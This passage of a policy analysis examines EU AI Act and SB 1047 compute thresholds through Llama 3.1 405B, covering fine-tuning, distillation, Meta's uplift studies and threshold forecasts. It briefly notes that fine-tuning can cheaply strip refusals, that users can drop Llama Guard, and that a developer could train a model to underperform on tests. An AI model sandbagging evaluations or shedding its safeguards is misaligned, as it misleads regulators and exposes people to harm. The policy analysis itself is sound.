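| Hermes 4 405B | 60 billion tokens | 1.5 × 10^23 | 1.2% |
| Fallback line | A third of 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 26% |
| One-third line | A third of 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 100% |

The Tülu figure is an upper limit for that stage because most examples are much shorter than 4,096 tokens. Neither model's figure includes the compute used to generate training data. Hermes 4 would reach the threshold only if generating its data took more than 80 times as much compute as fine-tuning.

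Many people fine-tune with far less compute. *Evolution of Meta's LLaMA Models and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Abdulla, Zubiaga and colleagues, 2025) describes methods that freeze the original weights and train a small add-on, often with well under 1 per cent as many parameters. One of these methods can fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model on a single chip in about a day. Even at an H100's peak 16-bit speed, that is fewer than 10^20 operations.

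Such methods save much more memory than computation. Training still runs every token through the whole frozen model and sends gradients back through it, so compute per token falls only from about six operations per parameter to a little over four. Someone training the 405B this way would reach the one-third threshold after roughly 7.8 trillion tokens instead of 5.2 trillion.

The Commission expects few modifications to meet the criterion for now and calls it forward-looking. Reinforcement learning could increase that number. In a law-journal article, *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg cite an estimate that post-training may have taken 40 per cent of the compute for OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. Post-training would then have used two-thirds as much compute as the rest of o1's training. A company that used the same proportion to modify someone else's open model would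 use twice the amount that makes it a provider.

### Who is responsible below the line

The guidelines do not settle who is responsible for the behaviour of Tülu 3 or Hermes 4 if their makers are not providers. In *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the law firm Orrick infers that the original provider stays responsible, even for changes it did not make. For these two models, that would be Meta.

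Orrick, relying on the Commission's Blue Guide, sees an exception to the one-third test when the modifier markets the model under its own name or trademark. Read broadly, this exception would leave the test with little effect, since people who publish a fine-tune usually give it a name of their own, as Ai2 and Nous Research did. It would also be hard to reconcile with the European Commission's FAQ, which says modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances", when the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. Hacker and Holweg also think branding a model should make a company its provider, but would let the company avoid this by choosing a fantasy name.

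They reject the idea that the original provider should answer for other people's fine-tuning, because the provider often will not know about it. The Commission's reasoning suggests a middle position. It justifies the one-third threshold partly by saying that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk. This implies that Meta can foresee smaller changes and should allow for them in its own risk assessment. Meta would have to judge what people could do to the 405B model on a modest budget, but would not have to track and document every version they made.

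Orrick advises providers to protect themselves by contract, for example by requiring modifiers to report their changes, accept audits and cover any resulting fines. Such terms could work for a company with a few business customers but are unrealistic for a model that anyone can download. Orrick warns that extra terms could make a provider lose the Act's open-source exemptions. Meta's licence requires users to cover third-party claims that arise from their use of the model, but not to report modifications.

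People harmed by a modified model may also be able to sue under other laws. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states have to transpose by December 2026, a company counts as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product and puts it on the market. The directive covers death, injury, and damage to consumers' property or data. Hacker and Holweg suggest deciding who is at fault by testing the original and modified models side by side. If only the modified model produces the harmful output, its maker would be liable. Open weights make this test easier because a court's expert can run the original without Meta's help.

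### Small changes with large effects

Compute is a poor measure of how much a modification affects a model's safeguards, because fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals with a tiny fraction of the compute needed to reach the one-third threshold. Hacker and Holweg add that even minimal fine-tuning can cause "emergent misalignment", in which a model's behaviour changes sharply in ways the developer did not expect. In their example, an organisation fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on hate speech. If the organisation is not a provider, and the original provider is not responsible for the change, nobody has to assess the new version.

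The Commission made the test relative because the compute needed to train on a given amount of data grows with the number of parameters. Under a fixed threshold, someone modifying a large model would become a provider after training on far less data than someone modifying a small one. The AI Office's draft set a fixed threshold of about 3 × 10^24 operations for any systemic-risk model. The relative test raised the threshold for the 405B almost fourfold.

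The Commission set the threshold for modifications high because a modification of that size probably uses a lot of new data, which matters for copyright, and probably changes the model enough to concern regulators and businesses that build on it. In its FAQ, the Commission also says it wants the vast majority of developers to be able to build on existing models without "excessive regulatory burden".

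These are good reasons to exempt ordinary fine-tuning, but they do not address the objection about safeguards. The AI Office came closer in its draft by assuming that no downstream modification had yet significantly changed systemic risk. That is plausible if the original provider has already tested a version without refusals, because removing them then creates little risk that the provider has not considered. It is less plausible for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released before any EU duty to test it applied.

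Under the final guidelines, the one-third compute threshold is only indicative, and the underlying standard includes a significant change in systemic risk. The Commission could therefore treat the maker of a small but dangerous fine-tune as a provider. Hacker and Holweg would make this a firm rule by keeping the compute threshold and adding a structured review of what could go wrong. Anyone whose modification created a major risk would become a provider regardless of compute.

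Their proposal fits the danger better but would require many developers of harmless fine-tunes to do a review. It would also miss some of the people its supporters worry about most. Because the Act covers only commercial supply, a hobbyist who uploads a version without refusals may not be a provider under any test.

Orrick notes that the guidelines do not specify whether compute from successive modifications is counted together. If a company trained the 405B model on 2 trillion tokens on three separate occasions, it would cross the threshold only if the compute from all three were combined.

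The Commission created another gap when it dropped a rule from the draft. Under that rule, a modifier would have entered the systemic-risk tier by taking a model from below 10^25 operations to above it, provided the modifier could be expected to know the original figure. Suppose a company uses 2 × 10^24 operations to modify a model that took 9 × 10^24 to train. The total is above 10^25, but the modification used only 22 per cent as much compute as the original training, so it does not meet the one-third criterion. The gap exists only for models that originally took between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 operations. Llama 3.1 70B, at 6.3 × 10^24, is too small because any modification that took it past 10^25 would also exceed a third of its original compute.

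### Distillation

In distillation, a smaller "student" model can learn from the text a larger "teacher" model generates or from the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token. Meta's licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 prohibited using the models' outputs to improve language models outside the Llama family. The Llama 3.1 licence was the first to allow this, and Meta promoted the 405B model as a teacher.

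Under the European Commission's guidelines, the developer of a distilled model counts the compute used to generate non-public training data with the teacher model, but not the compute used to train the teacher. With the 405B as teacher, a developer could generate around 12 trillion tokens before reaching 10^25 FLOP from generation alone. A developer who used someone else's public collection of Llama outputs would not count the compute used to generate them.

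When a developer reuses existing weights, the Commission includes the compute behind them in the new model's count. To make Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Ultra-253B, released in 2025, Nvidia cut the 405B down to 253 billion parameters and retrained it on about 150 billion tokens, partly by distillation. The model's cumulative count therefore includes Meta's 3.8 × 10^25 operations, whereas a new model trained only on the 405B's outputs would inherit none of them. Nvidia is still unlikely to be the provider, since its own training used far less than a third of Meta's compute.

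Hacker and Holweg consider a distilled model to be a new model and its maker to be the provider. They would also presume that a model distilled from one above a compute threshold has the capabilities the threshold is meant to indicate, unless evidence shows otherwise. The Commission has not adopted that presumption, though it can designate a capable distilled model individually.

Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta released in December 2024, shows how much the exclusion matters. Meta advertised it as performing similarly to the 405B at a much lower running cost, but did not disclose how much of its training data came from the 405B. If the 405B generated about 0.6 trillion tokens for it, as in the generous estimate for the 405B's own post-training, that would add about 5 × 10^23 operations to the roughly 6.3 × 10^24 for pre-training. The total would be about 6.8 × 10^24, below the EU threshold. If the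 Commission also counted the 405B's own training, the total would be about 4.5 × 10^25.

Llama 4 Maverick is a closer case. Abdulla and colleagues report that it has 17 billion active parameters (those that process any given token) and that Meta distilled it from Behemoth, which has 288 billion. Meta trained Maverick on about 22 trillion tokens, which took about 2.2 × 10^24 operations. Behemoth was still in training when Maverick came out in April 2025. Meta said its training data contained at least 30 trillion tokens, and training Behemoth on that many would take about 5.2 × 10^25 operations.

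Meta trained Maverick partly on the probabilities that Behemoth assigned to each next token. Calculating these takes a forward pass through Behemoth, which uses 576 billion operations per token, more than five times as many as training Maverick on the same token. Running these passes separately for all 22 trillion tokens would have taken 1.3 × 10^25 operations, enough to put Maverick above the EU threshold if they were counted.

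Meta avoided most of this computation by distilling Maverick while it was still training Behemoth. For most of the data, it could use forward passes that Behemoth's training already required, and these presumably fall under the exclusion for training a teacher. It ran extra passes only for data it added for the student. Even if that data made up nearly half of the 22 trillion tokens, the extra passes would add about 6.3 × 10^24 operations and bring Maverick's total to 8.6 × 10^24 before post-training. Maverick is therefore probably below the threshold, but the guidelines do not address this method specifically, and the answer depends on how Meta scheduled the work.

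### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, a bill by California state senator Scott Wiener, was clearer about who would be responsible for a modified model. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. This excluded Llama 3.1 405B but could have included a successor trained with three times the compute.

Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spending more than $10 million would have become the developer of a new covered model. If the fine-tuning fell short of either threshold, the original developer would have stayed responsible. It would have had to take reasonable care to prevent its own model and other people's modified versions from causing or materially enabling "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

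The compute threshold for fine-tuning was fixed, so as models grew, reaching it would have taken a smaller share of the original training compute, falling from 30 per cent for the smallest covered model to 3 per cent for one trained with 10^27 operations. The cost condition would have made little difference at first, because 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $49 million at Meta's training speed and $2 per chip-hour, nearly five times the $10 million minimum.

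Meta and prominent AI researchers such as Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng opposed the bill. Opponents argued that developers cannot control what others do with published weights, and would stop publishing them if they could be held liable for the results. They also objected to a requirement that developers be able to shut down their models, which is impossible for copies on other people's machines. Wiener amended the bill to limit this requirement to copies under the developer's control. In August 2024 he added the $10 million condition to reassure start-ups that fine-tune open models.

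Supporters, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, thought the duties were modest for companies that spend over $100 million on a model. The bill required companies to take reasonable care, but not to guarantee that nobody would misuse a model, and it did not ban open release.

The opponents were right that the duty would have been harder to meet for open models, because their developers cannot fix a weak safeguard after release. If tests showed that a cheap fine-tune could turn a model into a serious aid to mass killing, reasonable care would probably have required keeping the weights private. For a model without such capabilities, the main burden would have been testing and documentation. The bill would have restricted some open releases, mostly those with the strongest case for restriction.

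Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected mainly to its focus on the largest and most expensive models, rather than its effect on open ones, arguing that smaller models might prove equally dangerous. SB 53, which he signed a year later, does not make developers responsible for preventing harm from other people's modifications.

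## Whether training compute identifies the open models that carry risk

Newsom objected to SB 1047 on the grounds that a smaller model might be as dangerous as a large one. The same objection applies to any rule that selects models by training compute. The usual answer is that regulators should use compute only to choose which models to examine more closely, not to judge how dangerous they are. Llama 3.1 405B is a good test of that answer because Meta published its training compute, its benchmark scores and the results of its own tests for dangerous capabilities.

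### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that training compute can indicate a model's risk. Models trained with more compute predict text better, and models that predict text better tend to be more capable. More capable models can do more harm, because people can misuse them for more things and come to rely on them more. Each of these correlations is weak, so they call compute a "very crude proxy for risk".

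Training compute is an imperfect measure of risk, but there are practical reasons to use it. The figure is available before training, and it is hard to game because a developer who uses less compute with the same methods gets a weaker model. A cloud company can also check it without seeing how the model works. Capability tests are closer to what regulators care about, but small changes in the wording of a question can alter the results. A company can also choose the tests that suit it, or train a model to do badly on them.

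Heim and Koessler conclude that cruder measures should trigger lighter duties. Compute can justify notification, testing and a few precautions that a developer may later drop. The choice of safeguards should then depend on the test results. Similarly, the US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before studying the ecological risk in depth.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reaches much the same view by considering the consequences of mistakes. If crossing a threshold only means registering a model, a threshold that catches too many models just creates extra paperwork for some companies, but a rule that stops companies from deploying a model needs a careful weighing of costs and benefits. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) also says that laws use compute mainly because it is an easy, if imperfect, way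 to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance.

The EU's duties include mitigation and cybersecurity as well as paperwork. Heim and Koessler noted this in 2024 and wanted the Code of Practice to make mitigation depend on test results. The Code largely does so, since signatories test a model against criteria they set in advance.

### Hooker's objection

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relation between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed compute threshold to work. Better data, better training methods and distillation let developers get better performance from the same compute. On a public leaderboard of open models, the average score of the best small models (up to 13 billion parameters) rose from about 39 to 77 per cent in two years.

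Some of Hooker's evidence concerns model size rather than training compute. For example, Llama 3 8B easily beats Falcon 180B, an earlier open model with 22 times as many parameters. But Meta trained the smaller model on over four times as much text, so Falcon took only about five times as much compute. The example still counts against compute as a measure of capability, but less strongly than if Falcon had taken 22 times as much compute.

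Hooker's argument about where to put a threshold is stronger. Researchers are poor at predicting which abilities will appear at which scale, so legislators have no sound basis for choosing 10^25 or 10^26, and neither the EU nor the US justified its choice. For example, at least one biological model had already exceeded the American threshold of 10^23 for such models about sixfold without seeming much riskier than its predecessors.

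Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges the purpose of the thresholds. They argue that a threshold serves as a filter, which can be wrong quite often if its mistakes have minor consequences, and which does not have to mark the exact point where danger begins. They also expect the relation between compute and capability to weaken gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust.

A closer look at a flagged model can correct a false alarm, but it doesn't help with dangerous models that fall below the threshold. Their developers may never test them, and once the weights are open, a developer cannot take them back when somebody discovers the danger. A threshold for open models should therefore be judged mainly by the dangerous models it misses.

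### What Meta found when it tested the model

Meta ran two uplift studies, though no compute rule required them. Such studies compare what people can do with and without a model's help.

The first study, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, concerned cyberattacks. Meta recruited 62 internal volunteers, 31 experts in offensive security and 31 novices. Each volunteer first tried a simulated hacking challenge with the internet, then a different challenge of similar difficulty with both the internet and the 405B model. Meta compared how many phases of each challenge they completed. Neither the experts nor the novices did significantly better with the model.

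Everyone did the first challenge without the model and the second with it, so practice could have made the model look more useful than it was. This makes the lack of a clear benefit somewhat more convincing. But a study can reliably detect only a moderate or large effect in a group of 31, and if the second challenge was slightly harder, that could have hidden a real benefit.

The second study, on chemical and biological weapons, had a proper control group. Teams of two spent six hours writing a fictitious plan for an attack. Some teams had no formal scientific training, while others had some training and practical experience. The control teams could use only the internet. The other teams also had a Llama 3 model with web search, a library of hundreds of scientific papers and tools for running code. Specialists scored the plans.

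Meta found no significant uplift, either overall or in separate analyses of the 405B and 70B models and of chemical and biological scenarios. It concluded that the release had a low risk of adding to the danger from such weapons. Meta says a preliminary study confirmed that the sample was large enough, but it does not report the number of participants or the smallest effect the main study could have detected. "No significant uplift" could therefore mean that the models gave no help with such weapons or that they helped a little.

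Other limits of the studies matter more for an open release. Six hours is much less time than a determined group could spend. Meta does not report giving participants a version fine-tuned to stop refusing, although anyone with the weights can make one. The studies could also only test the model with the tools and techniques available in 2024.

Meta's automated security tests give a rough idea of whether more compute meant more risk, because they compare the 405B with the 70B, which was trained with a sixth of the compute. The 405B complied with 10.4 per cent of malicious requests to run code, against 3.8 per cent for the 70B. Meta also found that its larger models wrote more insecure code. But in simulated phishing conversations, the 70B succeeded in 24 per cent of attempts and the 405B in 14 per cent, although the 70B was also the judge, which could have biased the comparison. When Meta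 had the models attack a vulnerable computer on their own, both failed in every run (20 for the 70B and 23 for the 405B).

### Whether the EU line was too low

These results could mean that the EU set its threshold too low, since a model trained with 3.8 times that much compute gave no measurable help with the attacks that worry legislators most. They could equally mean that a 10^25 FLOP threshold would have worked as intended, by selecting a model for testing, which then showed the model to be fairly safe.

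One model cannot settle whether training compute identifies risky models. A hospital that screens for a rare disease expects most positive results to be false alarms, and does not abandon screening after the first one. A long series of models above 10^25 FLOP with clean test results would be better evidence that the threshold is too low, and Heim and Koessler agree that regulators should then raise it. The cost of each false alarm also matters, and a study with 62 volunteers is cheap compared with a training run that cost about $62 million in chip time.

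There was also good reason in 2024 to test the 405B for dangerous capabilities. Heim and Koessler placed models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations at the frontier of that time, where they thought models might be starting to show signs of such capabilities. Without tests, nobody could be confident that the 405B lacked them.

The argument that the EU threshold is only a filter is weaker once a model has been tested and found safe. Heim and Koessler read Article 52 as letting a provider stop testing and drop its precautions once evaluations show that a model poses no systemic risk. The Commission's later guidelines seem narrower, because they focus on whether a model matches the most advanced ones. The 405B roughly matched them in July 2024, so a test that found no weapons risk would probably not have removed it from the systemic-risk tier. Meta would have had little left to mitigate,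 but it would still have had to report incidents and keep assessing risks.

Overall, Meta's studies are weak evidence against the EU threshold. Models that matched the 405B with far less compute are stronger evidence.

### Similar scores from far less compute

Two such models, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, appeared in December 2024, five months after the 405B. Llama 3.3 70B took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations to pre-train. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion process any given token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

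The table gives the scores that Meta and DeepSeek published when they released these models, next to Meta's scores for the 405B.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Share of the 405B's compute | 100% | 17% | 9% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 88.6 | 86.0 | 88.5 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 73.3 | 68.9 | 75.9 |
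| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 51.1 | 50.5 | 59.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 88.6 | 92.1 | 86.1 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 73.8 | 77.0 | 90.2 |

The comparison is inexact because DeepSeek used a subset of 500 MATH problems, on which the 405B also scored 73.8, and the companies' testing methods differ in other ways. Still, Llama 3.3 70B was close to the 405B on most of these tests, and DeepSeek-V3 matched or beat the 405B on nearly all of them.

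The compute figures for both models also leave out help from other models. Meta had the 405B available as a teacher, whose training compute the Commission would not count, and DeepSeek trained V3 partly on reasoning examples from another of its models. The 405B's dense design also meant that it needed a lot of compute to reach these scores.

The EU threshold therefore separated models of similar ability. Under the Act, the 405B is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, but DeepSeek-V3 is not, because its training used only a third of the threshold compute. The Commission could still designate V3 individually, but it would first have to notice the model, most likely after its release.

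The tier is supposed to contain the most capable models, but by late 2024 a developer could build an open model as capable as the 405B without coming near the threshold. The complaints that the threshold caught a harmless model and missed equally capable ones partly cancel out. If the 405B was harmless in 2024, missing a model of similar ability probably did little damage, and if DeepSeek-V3 deserved a closer look, so did the 405B. Benchmark scores also don't measure danger, since two models with the same MMLU score could differ in how much they know about pathogens.

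### What improving methods do to a fixed line

Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Each year, developers therefore need about a sixth as much compute as the year before to reach the same capability. At that rate, the compute needed falls about 36-fold over two years.

| Date | Compute needed to match the 405B (FLOP) | Chip cost at $2 an hour | Compute needed in July 2024 to match a 10^25 run (FLOP) |
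|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | $62 million | 10^25 |
| July 2025 | 6.3 × 10^24 | $10 million | 6 × 10^25 |
| July 2026 | 1.1 × 10^24 | $1.7 million | 3.6 × 10^26 |

At this rate, a developer could match the 405B without crossing the EU threshold from about April 2025. None of the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied by then. By July 2026, a developer who stayed just below 10^25 FLOP could train a model that in July 2024 would have taken more than nine times the compute used for the 405B.

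The sixfold figure is an average, and individual models can be far from it. At that rate, the compute needed would have fallen by only about half in the five months between the 405B and DeepSeek-V3, but DeepSeek-V3 took less than a tenth of the 405B's compute. The conclusion does not depend on the exact rate, because any improvement faster than about twofold a year would have brought a model like the 405B below the EU threshold within two years.

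It is harder to say which way the threshold should have moved. To keep covering models of the same ability, it would have had to fall from 10^25 to about 2.8 × 10^23 in two years. That is close to the 10^23 at which the Commission starts to treat a language model as general-purpose, so the tier would have included a large share of general-purpose models. Covering only the most advanced models would have meant raising the threshold, to 1.6 × 10^26 over the same two years if the largest training runs kept growing fourfold a year, as they had when Heim and Koessler wrote.

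Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on what the rule is for. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which is a reason to raise the threshold as those models improve. People who worry about weapons care about a fixed level of ability, since a model that can help someone make a weapon does not become safer when a better one comes out. Heim and Koessler add that society may get better at defending itself, so the threshold would not have to fall as fast as efficiency improves.

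Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends compute thresholds by arguing that new dangers will probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute. Regulators who watch those models would then get a warning, even if smaller models catch up later.

This defence works better for closed models than for open ones. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a closed model trained with 10^26 operations. If the compute needed to reproduce it falls sixfold a year, an open-weight developer could do so with less than 10^25 operations after about 15 months. Regulators would know by then that the ability existed, but they could not use the threshold to identify which open release had it.

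### Frontier models below 10^26

According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish announced on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He said that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute, and that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms.

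Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, repeated the disclosure the same day in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). (He is the Kaplan of the 2020 scaling-laws paper, not Meta's Joel Kaplan.) He also wrote that compute may still be the most important resource for AI research.

The figure apparently includes reinforcement learning and other post-training, according to a discussion that backslashN started the next day on the forum LessWrong (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). But "most" allows exceptions. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26 FLOP and that some of its mid-sized Opus models used less.

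The disclosure is a serious problem for a threshold of 10^26. In 2024, BIS said that practically every model in use had been trained with less compute than that, and Heim and Koessler considered the threshold a way to catch models beyond the frontier of the time. Two years later, some models at the frontier are still below it, so they are not "frontier models" under the state laws that use 10^26. McCandlish said that relying on this threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face outside the rules.

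Anthropic believes that it trains models more efficiently than its competitors, though it cannot be sure because they keep their figures secret. If it is right, some competitors may have used more compute to build weaker models, which would also count against Transformer's argument that the most advanced models are the ones with the most compute.

The disclosure is less informative about the EU threshold, because Anthropic did not publish exact figures and a model below 10^26 may still be well above 10^25. The models it covers are also closed, so Anthropic can monitor and correct them. But efficient methods tend to spread, and an open-weight developer who learned to train as efficiently could release a model near the 2026 frontier that no American threshold covers.

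### Compute spent after pre-training

Pre-training took most of the compute for the 405B, and Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024 that regulators count only pre-training compute. They reasoned that fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much compute and that scaling laws described only pre-training. That advice is now outdated. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores on its combined index have risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning, which follows pre-training and in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes.

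Kaplan's figures show how much this later training can add. They compare models by pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text and falls as pre-training compute rises. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports almost identical losses for OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3, between 0.902 and 0.904, but scores of 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. A rule based on pre-training alone would have ranked GPT-4.5 as the most advanced of the four, although o3 was much more capable.

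Heim and Koessler expected better post-training to help all models, but not to let one overtake models with far more pre-training, which is roughly what OpenAI's o3 did. This suggests the Commission was right to count the compute used for reinforcement learning and synthetic data, although including it helps only if the later training uses a lot of compute.

Training compute does not always identify the open models that carry risk. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model made from DeepSeek-V3 by reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on the AIME, a hard mathematics competition, compared with 39.2 per cent for V3. DeepSeek reports that the extra training took about 5 per cent as many chip-hours as training V3. Even if all of that is added to V3's total, R1 used about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, a little over a third of the EU threshold.

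Users can also use more compute when they run a model, for example by letting it reason for longer or by generating many answers and keeping the best. No training threshold counts this compute. If the 405B makes 10,000 attempts at a problem, each 10,000 tokens long, it uses about 8 × 10^19 operations, less than 1/400,000 of its training compute. Repeated attempts help most when a computer can check the answers, as with code, and much less when checking requires laboratory work.

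*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that users could apply extra inference compute to lift a model from below a threshold to the level of models above it, which would threaten the whole approach. It also notes that the benefits of extra compute tend to level off and that getting past that point takes substantial research, so someone who ran a GPT-4-level model with 100,000 times the usual compute might waste most of it. Including inference compute in the threshold would be difficult because the total would depend on how people use the model as well as on the model itself.

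Both sides of the debate cite an estimate that improvements made after pre-training can be equivalent to a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, the equivalent compute would be 1.9 × 10^26 to 7.6 × 10^26 operations. For Llama 3.3 70B, it would be 3.2 × 10^25 to 1.3 × 10^26, and even the low end is above the EU threshold. Hooker takes the estimate as a reason to distrust thresholds. Heim and Koessler suggest setting them about ten times lower than regulators otherwise would, to leave a margin for future techniques.

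The margin matters more for open weights. A company that hosts a model can limit each customer's compute and retest the model when a new technique appears. Meta could do neither for copies of the 405B on other people's machines. Its studies measured what the model could do in 2024, but people can combine the same weights with any technique published since.

### What compute leaves out of an open release

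Training Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, and the figure would be the same if Meta had kept the weights on its own servers instead of publishing them. The EU and US thresholds therefore treat open and hosted models alike. A company can correct a mistake about a model it hosts, but once it publishes the weights, the mistake lasts as long as people keep copies. This is a reason to examine open models more closely than hosted ones with the same training compute, and the thresholds provide no way to do so.

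Compute is also a poor guide to how many people will use an open model. Heim and Koessler expect more capable models to have more users, which is plausible for hosted models because the company supplies the hardware. But people who download a model have to run it themselves. The 405B needs about 810 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per parameter. A 70-billion-parameter model needs 140, or about 35 if compressed to 4 bits, which a powerful workstation can hold. Llama 3.3 70B could therefore reach many people who could never run the 405B. It scores similarly on most of Meta's tests, but only the 405B is above the threshold.

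The AI Act lets the Commission consider a model's reach separately from its training compute. It presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if it has at least 10,000 registered business users there. That test is hard to apply to open weights, because a company that gets a copy from someone other than Meta has no reason to register with Meta.

Safeguards are the only factor that a compute threshold may benefit from ignoring. Hooker objects that a threshold treats two models with the same compute as equally risky even if only one has had safety training. This criticism is fair for hosted models, but the difference in risk is much smaller for open-weight models because users can undo the safety training with a little fine-tuning.

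Users can remove some of Meta's safeguards without any fine-tuning. Meta released the 405B alongside Llama Guard 3, a separate small model that screens requests and answers for harmful content. In Meta's benchmarks, it reduced violations of the company's safety rules by an average of 65 per cent. In English, it cut them by 86 per cent when it screened both requests and answers, but it also roughly doubled the number of harmless requests refused. Someone who runs the 405B on their own machine can leave Llama Guard out, and even users with no bad intentions have a reason to do so, since it avoids the extra refusals.

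## Proposals to move, supplement or replace the compute lines

The number of models above a fixed compute threshold grows every year, because chips get faster and companies buy more of them. Governments could raise the threshold, tie it to the largest current training run, or select models by something other than compute. They also have to decide whether open-weight models need stricter rules than hosted ones.

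### How many models a fixed threshold catches

The best public count of models above 10^25 operations is Epoch AI's list of 33, which runs to mid-2025. Epoch AI searched the recent releases of large developers, the top of several leaderboards and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face. It counted the 405B once and ignored fine-tunes of it. Of the 25 models for which it gives a compute estimate, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 are above 10^26, and the Opus 4 figure is speculative.

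Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10^25 by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. For 10^26 the range is 45 to 148 and the median is 81. Both are 90 per cent ranges. The method has four steps:

1. Project the compute available for all AI work. One source suggests growth of 3.4 times a year and historical data suggest 6.3 times. Giving the first figure three times the weight of the second produces about 4.1.
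2. Assume that 40 per cent of this compute goes into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to running models, experiments and other uses.
3. Divide the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90 per cent went into models within a factor of ten of the largest.
4. Draw models at random in each size range until the compute runs out, then count those above the threshold.

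The forecast could be too low, because the underlying database covers only notable models. It could also be too high as a guide to the EU's workload, because it includes models that nobody offers in Europe and video generators that may not count as general-purpose. The pattern in the third step may also not have held. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 operations in training is a reason to doubt the forecast for that threshold, but it is weak evidence about the 10^25 threshold.

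The EU has few people to review these models. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, or roughly one for each model on Epoch AI's list. At Kumar and Manning's median for 2028, each would have four or five models to cover. Providers do most of the testing themselves, but someone still has to read the reports and check the doubtful ones.

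### A threshold that moves with the largest run

Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold set at one-tenth of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is that 14 to 16 new models a year would exceed it between 2025 and 2028, with a 90 per cent range of 6 to 35. The number stays steady because it depends on how developers divide their compute among models, and growth in total compute has little effect on it.

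When Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, the largest training run on Epoch AI's list was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at an estimated 5.0 × 10^25 operations. The relative threshold would have been 5.0 × 10^24, half the EU's figure. The 405B used 7.6 times that amount. Llama 3.1 70B, which used too little compute to trigger the EU presumption, would also have exceeded the relative threshold.

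Grok-3's release in February 2025 raised the threshold to 4.6 × 10^25. The 405B would then have been 17 per cent below the threshold, less than seven months after the 405B's own release and before any EU duty for general-purpose models applied. The size of the largest run as of December 2026 is not public, but that run cannot be smaller than Grok-3's, so the 405B would still be below the threshold.

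The same jump shows the main weakness of a relative threshold, which is that one company's unusually large run can exclude other leading models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released a week after Grok-3, was one of the best models available, but it would have fallen below the threshold because Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 3.4 × 10^25 operations. The problem could be worse now, because if anyone has trained a model with more than 10^27 operations, the threshold would be above 10^26 and most of the Claude models of 2026 would fall below it.

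In another study called *Training Compute Thresholds*, written for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) raise further objections. They point out that developers could not plan around a threshold that a competitor might change, and that a leading company could disclose a large run to raise it. They suggest tying the threshold to the general trend in large runs, which no single company could shift so easily.

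For open-weight models, the rule would also have to specify whether a model can leave the tier. Kumar and Manning count models at release. If the law did the same, the 405B would stay in the tier permanently. If regulators instead reclassified old models whenever the threshold rose, Meta's duties would have ended in February 2025, although every copy would have remained just as capable.

### The EU review

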